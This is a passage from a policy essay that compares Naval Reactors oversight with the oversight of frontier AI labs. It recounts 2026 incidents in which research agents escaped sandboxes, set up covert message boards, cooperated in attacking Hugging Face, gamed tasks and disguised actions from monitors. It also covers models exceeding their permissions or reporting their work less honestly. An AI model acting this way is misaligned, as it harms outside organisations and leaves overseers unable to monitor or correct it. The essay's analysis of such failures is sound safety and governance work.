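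OpenAI's engineers made a less obvious mistake in their response on July 5. They treated the compromised service as something to repair, and they erased the messages when they rebuilt it. But the company had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. A repaired valve works as designed, but repairing the service did not undo what the model had learned, and its agents soon improvised another message board.

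Nobody had predicted the scale of the cooperation. OpenAI trains models to work together through an approved tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. Some agents took on the job of assigning work to others, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments for the group that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in, although METR found that they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

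Within hours the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym, and they assumed in their reasoning that a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers reached the wrong way. METR inferred that they went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

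OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as cheating by finding solutions online. METR's reading is better supported because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. However, they had to leave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The disagreement matters for safety planning. If agents are looking for answers, a project can keep the answers out of reach, but it is hard to imagine any engineer listing the failure METR describes, in which agents attack another company to learn about a grader that does not exist.

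One of the three investigators called the incident a major warning shot and wrote an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. People who study this kind of misbehavior professionally, then, had not expected it in this form. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet more than six weeks before the breach. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company now regards the incident as a failure of alignment (getting models to act as intended) as much as of security.

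### Would the naval practices have helped?

The eight practices of the Naval Reactors model would have had very different effects on these events:

1. One qualified head with a long term might have shortened the breach. Such a person could have connected what one team saw in May with the alert in June, but only if both reports had reached the same desk.
2. Authority from two departments would have made no difference. Neither report describes anyone who wanted to stop the tests and lacked the power or the money.
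3. A technical headquarters staff would have helped if its responsibilities overlapped. OpenAI's responders were already experts, and on June 27 they correctly identified the test behind the alert. At Naval Reactors, several sections would have had to agree that the alert was harmless or put their disagreement on record.
4. A resident representative could well have prevented the breach. Somebody who did not need the test results could have insisted on June 27 that the run stop until the alert had an explanation. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI's offices only on July 29.
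5. Operator qualification would probably have prevented it, provided that the course taught the right rule. The staff on call knew roughly what the agents were doing and thought it acceptable. A trained operator would have practiced stopping a run whenever agents crossed a boundary, whatever the reason.
6. A remote prototype with wide margins, like the Navy's in Idaho, would have prevented the attack on an outside company. OpenAI's sandboxes served a similar purpose, but they depended on a service that could reach the internet.
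7. Early reporting of small faults had the best chance of all. Staff saw part of the problem in late May, late June and early July. A rule that testing could not resume until somebody explained the agents' behavior, as well as fixing the software, would probably have uncovered the message board before July 7.
8. Self-regulation would have made no difference, because OpenAI already wrote and enforced its own rules.

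The decision on June 27 was harder than it looks in hindsight. The agents were taking a test of their ability to break into computers, so an alert about them exploring a network could easily have looked like expected behavior. A rule for stopping such a test has to specify where the agents may go, because their behavior will look like an attack even when they are doing what the researchers asked.

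OpenAI's new rules come close to naval practice on this point. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, much as NASA's managers had expected engineers to prove the foam was a threat.

### Other companies, three pauses and a shelved model

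Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their models reached real organizations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In August, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The badly configured tests look like ordinary lapses, and Anadolu's account shows no sign of hundreds of agents cooperating. But METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so the behavior is probably not specific to OpenAI's training.

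OpenAI made its own pauses one at a time, for different reasons:

- In August it stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI said that it needed the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind, which it restarted on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.
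- In September a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then resumed on October 1, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The pause lasted less than two weeks.
- Days after the September escape, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was not involved in it. The company's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor at reporting honestly what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview. In mid-November OpenAI still listed the model among those it was holding back.

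OpenAI itself chose when each pause began and what had to happen before it ended. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and the attack on Hugging Face was the worst of these cases.

### How far tests and monitoring can be trusted

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. OpenAI met a related problem that summer, when a small group of its employees tried a model trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote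 new tests based on the failures and then restored limited use.

The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side, because internal tests did detect that the model was less honest and more inclined to exceed its instructions than its predecessor. But testers already knew to look for both faults. Tests seem to measure known faults fairly well but reveal unknown ones poorly, which was also the problem with the examinations that the Three Mile Island operators had passed.

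Monitoring a model while it works could fill some of this gap, since a monitor can react to behavior that nobody tested for. OpenAI's new system uses signals from inside the model, along with other models that review its reasoning and actions. OpenAI tested the system on the July records. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test because OpenAI built the system after studying that incident.

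The September escape was a better test, since nobody knew it was coming. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. By then the model had reached the internet, and it sent a question to a public chatbot.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the monitors depend heavily on models writing down what they are doing. In July the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about cheating, but they also disguised actions in at least 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, all in small tests. Second, METR and Redwood reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not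 verified this.

Monitoring is also expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the figure in its title. For the hypothetical training run described earlier, which costs $200,000 an hour, an extra 20% would come to about $960,000 a day, but the project would lose as much by standing idle for about five hours.

### The three conditions

Naval Reactors could govern its work because it had a theory of how a reactor behaves, a safety margin its engineers could measure, and time to intervene. The July incident is a fairly good test of whether AI has the same advantages.

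Researchers did have part of a theory. They have long known that models find unintended ways to earn a reward, which they call reward hacking, and OpenAI was writing about this a decade ago. From that work, an engineer could have predicted that persistent agents with impossible tasks would look for ways to cheat, but not how many would cheat, whether they would cooperate or how far they would go. The reactor equations hold even for a core that nobody has yet built, whereas the patterns OpenAI found, such as agents joining the message board more often when they had longer to work, describe models that it had already run.

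The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of METR's unanswered questions, including whether particular rounds of training strengthened the behavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time a company might have replaced the model.

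A measurable margin is the weakest of the three. Looking back at one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that, before the breach, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply. Engineers could watch these numbers during future training, and a sudden rise would be a good reason to stop. But nobody knows what value means danger, whereas a reactor physicist can say how far a plant is from prompt critical because the limit is known.

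Counting escapes doesn't give much margin either. Suppose 30,000 agents try to break out of a sandbox and none succeeds. By the arithmetic used for the Navy's record, this rules out only escape rates above about one in 10,000. A real run with 30,000 agents could still produce three escapes, and in July one agent's first message was enough to start the main board. The result would also apply only to the model tested.

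OpenAI's other safeguards have the same problem. In its experiments, the instructions and software that customers' agents run with reduced their tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have been left, perhaps with no others to cooperate with. That would be a large improvement, but it would not rule out an attack.

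OpenAI had plenty of time to intervene. Two weeks passed between the June 27 alert and the breach, and even the agents' last escape left more than a day, compared with about a minute for a submarine's reactor operator. OpenAI has since tried to shorten its response time. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

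With the September response times, alert, human attention and shutdown could together take about 19 minutes if the person decided immediately. If agents worked a hundred times faster, the 30 hours available in July would shrink to 18 minutes. Physics doesn't keep the time available to respond long, as it does for a reactor, so an AI project would have to create its own delay, for instance by making every connection out of a test environment wait an hour for a person's approval.

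### Safety cases before training

OpenAI proposed a larger change on September 28. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases like those Hastings-Woodhouse wanted a national project to present to its board. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to other safety-critical industries, where safety cases address whether a system is safe to deploy.

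OpenAI's proposal moves the safety argument to an earlier stage, because the July agents did their damage before the research model was deployed. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the work, and how they investigate misbehavior. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says rigorous ones are harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented behavior. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November 18 and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

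A safety case for the tests that restarted on July 7 would have had to support the claim that the agents could not reach anyone outside OpenAI. The evidence would have been the rebuilt service and the repaired flaw. A reviewer would have asked why the agents had taken over the old service, and to answer, the author would have needed to read what the agents had been writing. That question alone might have prevented the breach, even if nobody could have quantified the risk.

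An engineer can also tell from a design margin how wrong the assumptions can be before something breaks. A safety case that relies on several barriers can imitate this by combining their failure rates, but the result depends on whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose two barriers each fail in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together in one run out of 10,000. If one in ten failures of the first barrier comes from something that also defeats the second, both fail in roughly one run out of 1,000. The naval engineers on Prometheus rejected heat pipes partly because they worried about a shared cause of failure. In July the shared service was such a cause, since agents used it both to communicate with one another and to reach the internet.

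Removing the internet connection altogether is the closest thing AI has to a design margin. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. An engineer can check that a cable is missing, and its absence does not depend on how clever the model is. Even so, removing every route was hard. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how teams of the company's own agents attacked the rebuilt environment and found ways to escape from hardened machines, reach the internet and communicate between separate tasks. The company says it fixed these flaws before training resumed. The testing served the purpose of a prototype by revealing the flaws beforehand, rather than on somebody else's network.

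A safety case based on containment could therefore become fairly strong, especially if outsiders checked it, but one based on the model's own behavior would be much weaker. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends on isolation and monitoring during research. When people start to use a model for real work, it needs files, networks and permission to act, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. The safety argument then depends more on alignment, its least measurable part, just as more people are exposed to the model. OpenAI has added a compulsory alignment test before employees can use a model widely.

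The Naval Reactors program never faced this choice, because a submarine's reactor stays sealed in its compartment and only its power leaves. A government AI project could do something similar only with a narrow tool, such as one for repairing power-station software. It could keep the tool on a closed network and have a few cleared engineers check its results before applying them.

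## Overseeing contractors: what the US government can see inside AI companies

US officials seem to have learned most of what they know about the July breach from OpenAI and investigators it had invited. The companies that built reactors for Rickover worked under much closer supervision.

### The Navy's engineers at the contractor's site

An overseer has to be able to see the work, demand changes to it and stop it. Ordinary government procurement gives officials little of this power. Rickover held the contractor responsible for delivering, but Yang describes how he also hired technical experts into his own office and sent them to live at the contractors' sites. They reported delays and faults directly to him.

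Rickover hired his representatives first and posted them afterward, so they arrived knowing the technology and his standards, and their careers still depended on headquarters. He also forbade friendships that might weaken that tie. He told one officer not to have dinner with the contractor's people or let their wives become friendly, and said, "You're not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs". He was worried about what political scientists call capture, in which overseers come to share the outlook of the people they oversee.

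The government needs fairly few people to oversee naval reactor contractors. About 300 engineers at headquarters oversee laboratories with nearly 8,000 employees, or one engineer for every 27. They also oversee the shipyards and suppliers. For fiscal year 2023, the Department of Energy budgeted about $58 million for its own naval reactors staff, under 3 percent of the roughly $2.1 billion it gave the program. The share is somewhat higher in practice because the Navy pays some of the staff.

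The government also owns the laboratories, so the Navy can replace a contractor without losing one. Westinghouse ran Bettis for about fifty years, Bechtel replaced it at the end of the 1990s, and Fluor has run both Bettis and Knolls since 2018. The buildings and most of the employees stayed in place each time.

### The Commerce Department's testing center

The government's main technical office for frontier AI is a small center in the Commerce Department. It started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. The center cannot make a company sign such an agreement, open its files or delay a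 release.

According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has filled in since. The center has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

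Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could now soften or bury the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both are plausible, but the center's head has no fixed term and so has little protection after an unwelcome finding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to write the center into law. That would make the center harder to abolish but would not by itself give it a right to enter companies.

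The budget would limit the center even with that right. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves almost nothing for computing. Posting six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House agreement in September would take 36.

A small office also has to borrow expertise. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale, which published the test, has close ties to the industry, since Meta bought 49 percent of it in 2025. The test may be good, but Rickover would have wanted someone in his own office who could have written it.

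### What the White House has ordered and agreed

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), links the order to fears about what the models could do in cyberattacks. Companies can stay out of the scheme without breaking any rule. An examination before release would also come too late for dangers like the July breach, which happened during testing.

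The government used a much stronger tool that same month, when an export-control directive suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Export-control law lets officials forbid a company to pass technology to foreign countries or to foreign citizens, even those living in the United States. Companies must obey, but the law concerns who receives a technology, so officials can enforce it without knowing how a model behaves, and it doesn't let them supervise training inside the country. Anthropic later released newer versions, including Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz's *AI #195* described in November as suited to the hardest tasks.

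On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to extracts in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them independently, and a committee of independent board members will receive the reports.

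The outside auditor resembles Rickover's representative, except that the company chooses the auditor and the auditor reports to the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The Associated Press adds that the administration hasn't explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

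Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four came from AI research, whereas the director of Naval Reactors must be a specialist.

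The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The deadline is February 1, 2027 if the count starts from the Force's creation on October 4 (MeriTalk, 2026), or February 12 if it starts from the October 15 meeting that adopted its charter (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, but it did ask the president's science advisers for a study that will cover "model control and accountability".

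Clayton has ruled out a pause in developing more advanced models. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. These laws mostly apply after the harm is done, while an on-site representative can object beforehand. Clayton also told an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reports.

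The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will mostly coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI.

The table compares these powers with the Navy's.

| Arrangement | What the government may see | What it may demand | What it may stop |
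|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | All the contractor's work on its plants | Any technical change | Any of that work |
| CAISSI | Models that companies choose to share | Nothing | Nothing |
| June 2026 order | Models before release, if the company takes part | Nothing | Nothing |
| Export controls | Records of who receives a technology | Licenses for transfers | Foreign access to a model |
| White House Accord | Nothing by right | Nothing by right | Nothing |
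| Super Intelligence Force | What companies report | Prompt reports, so far by pressure and not by law | Nothing itself, though the FTC can investigate and sue |

### Reporting incidents

In October the government learned that an Anthropic model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website between May and August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it instead. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

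The Force responded that AI developers must immediately disclose such incidents and repair any harm. Clayton said it had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations fix their systems. Michael is designing a process for the companies to report problems, but neither he nor Clayton has yet announced a penalty for failing to report them.

Two days after Clayton's group first met, officials could have pointed to a fairly good definition of what companies should report.

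On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. A "near-miss" stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

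OpenAI's June 27 alert would have counted as at least a near-miss, so the definitions are close to Rickover's rule about reporting problems while they are small. The definitions exclude actions that an outsider caused, for example by planting instructions in a web page. That exclusion may be hard to apply if an agent picks up a hint from a stranger and then goes much further than the stranger intended.

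The binding rules set a much higher threshold. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires companies to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and to report some kinds of deception by a model that point to a catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation.

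ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents, but only months or years after an engineer could have used them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest current equivalent to resident representatives is a team from METR, a nonprofit. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving the team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and the use of internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can remove customer data, legally privileged material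 and some details of how its models are built.

These terms are an improvement on those METR had in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published results (METR 2026). At Anthropic, METR may also say publicly what kind of material the company removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which does narrow reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

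OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the agreements fall short of the promise. Apollo will work inside the company for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

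Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee outside the approved list who contacts them, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, a critic quoted in the report, objects that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

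An assessor under these rules would probably have missed the warnings before the July breach, because the relevant facts were spread among several teams and nobody at the company knew whom an outsider needed to interview. Even an assessor with full access would have difficulty seeing everything. The investigators who studied the breach had six days on site, far too few to read the records themselves.

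Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. Rickover would have found this alarming, but both positions make sense, because his representatives had a right to the contractor's drawings regardless of goodwill, while METR depends on employees' willingness to talk. METR's staff and the lab employees also come from the same small profession, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. That background helps METR know what to ask for but makes strict social distance unrealistic.

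Access is more of a worry than money. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew that access.

Even a friendly company will withhold some of the evidence. In a November study, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company had redacted a lot because the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That is a respectable reason, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's reading of data that nobody else can check. A government inspector with a security clearance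 could check the data without publishing it.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of keeping inspectors permanently inside large banks. Bank inspectors are in a stronger position than METR because they have a legal right to the records and an agency behind them that can order changes. Even so, banking shows that presence and legal rights may not be enough. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan Chase, and traders there still lost about $6 billion on positions that the bank had not properly reported. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open warnings against it. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

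### Who needs whom

A contractor will accept close supervision only if *g* − *c* is greater than *v*, where *g* is the profit on the government's contract, *c* is the cost of supervision to the company, including delays and lost secrets, and *v* is the profit the same people and equipment could earn elsewhere.

For naval reactors, *v* was close to zero. No one but the Navy wanted a submarine reactor, and until Congress changed the law in 1954, private companies could not own reactors of any kind. Westinghouse and General Electric had plenty of other customers, but they couldn't move the reactor work to any of them. They also expected the experience to help them sell power stations later, which raised *g*. Engineers who wanted to work on reactors had few other places to go, which must have helped Rickover hire.

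AI companies are in nearly the opposite position. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI expected to finish that year with annualized revenue above $20 billion, more than eight times the Energy Department's latest budget request for Naval Reactors. That figure is already old. At $20 billion, a week's sales come to about $385 million. If supervision delayed the company's main product, and each week of delay cost a tenth of a week's sales, or about $38 million, the delay would wipe out the profit on a $1 billion government contract with a 10 percent margin in less than three weeks. The percentages are guesses, but higher revenue would make the contract an even weaker incentive.

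Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, which gave it another source of money and many more owners who want growth. But securities law also makes it liable for misleading investors about serious risks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can demand its records. This is one of the few binding ways for the government to see inside a frontier AI company, although its purpose is to protect shareholders.

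Pay is harder to fix than contracts. Most federal employees could earn no more than about $195,000 in 2025. Altman claimed that year that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people receive such offers, but ordinary researchers at these companies also earn several times the federal maximum. A researcher who became the government's representative would have to accept a large pay cut and might return to the industry a few years later, whereas Rickover wanted people who expected to stay.

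A state-run project would partly change the balance between the government and its contractors. If the government owned the site and the chips, a contractor could not use them for other customers, and the government could replace the contractor as it did at Bettis. The government could afford this at a modest scale. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 chips would cost about $1.75 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of the Energy Department's request for Naval Reactors. But the largest companies plan to use far more chips than that, and the government would have to keep up with them to stay at the frontier.

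The contractor's employees would still have other job offers. Federal pay limits don't apply to a contractor's staff at a government laboratory, but Congress would notice salaries in the millions. The company would also bring its own training methods, and it would resist showing them to officials who might later work for a rival. Naval Reactors avoided this problem because the government paid for the designs from the start. An AI project that began with a company's existing model would have to buy the methods or proceed without seeing all of them.

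### Three proposed remedies

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed using federally funded research centers or a national AI laboratory. The government pays for these centers, but a university or nonprofit runs them and sets salaries outside the civil service. Federal purchasing rules let the centers see sensitive government and supplier data, and in return bar them from competing with private companies. The Aerospace Corporation, which checks Air Force rockets, is one of them.

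This would deal with part of the pay problem and some of the fear about trade secrets. A center with 200 specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $100 million a year before it bought any computing. That is ten times CAISI's budget, but still small compared with what the companies spend. A more serious problem is that people who only inspect frontier models may fall behind those who train them. Rickover's engineers kept their judgment sharp by making the design decisions, so a laboratory that trained its own models would suit the purpose better than an office of auditors.

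In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body. AI companies could easily pay for it, and it could match their salaries, but the companies could also capture it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is a better example of an industry-funded body, but it could rely on a federal regulator with the power to close plants.

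Antitrust law is a less familiar obstacle. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among AI developers to slow down. A standards body that told its members to delay a model would invite more of these suits unless Congress protected it. The financial industry has had a model for this since the 1930s. Brokers pay for their own regulator, which can fine and expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

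Mandatory vetting would give the government the power it lacks, but it would require a new law. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, includes independent evaluation. Several states have already acted, including Illinois, which requires safety audits, and California, which is setting up a process to approve AI auditors. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies, and congressional committees can compel testimony. A new law would still need the signature of a president who prefers to let the companies police themselves, or enough votes to override his veto.

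The vetting office would also have to handle bursts of work. In late November Mowshowitz listed five recent models from three companies: Fable 5.2, two versions of GPT-6.2, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. If each needed eight people for four weeks and all five arrived together, the office would need 40 specialists at once, more than CAISSI could pay for with its whole budget. The office would then be tempted to let the companies do most of the checking.

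American aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of its aircraft on the government's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the respondents who did this work said they felt undue pressure. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later concluded that the regulator had delegated too much. If an understaffed office relied on AI companies' employees in the same way, its vetting could be worse than none, because the public would believe that someone independent had checked.

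Secrecy will cause trouble under any of these plans. The government has good reasons to keep some test results private, since a precise account of how a model helps with chemical weapons would help people who want to make them. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security lets officials make decisions of great public importance without explaining them. CAISSI's silence suggests he has a point. If the government ran the project itself, it could see far more than it can today and would have more reason to hide what it saw. Congress could require the vetting office to publish its verdict on every model and its reasons for stopping or allowing it, with the dangerous details in a separate report for members with clearances.
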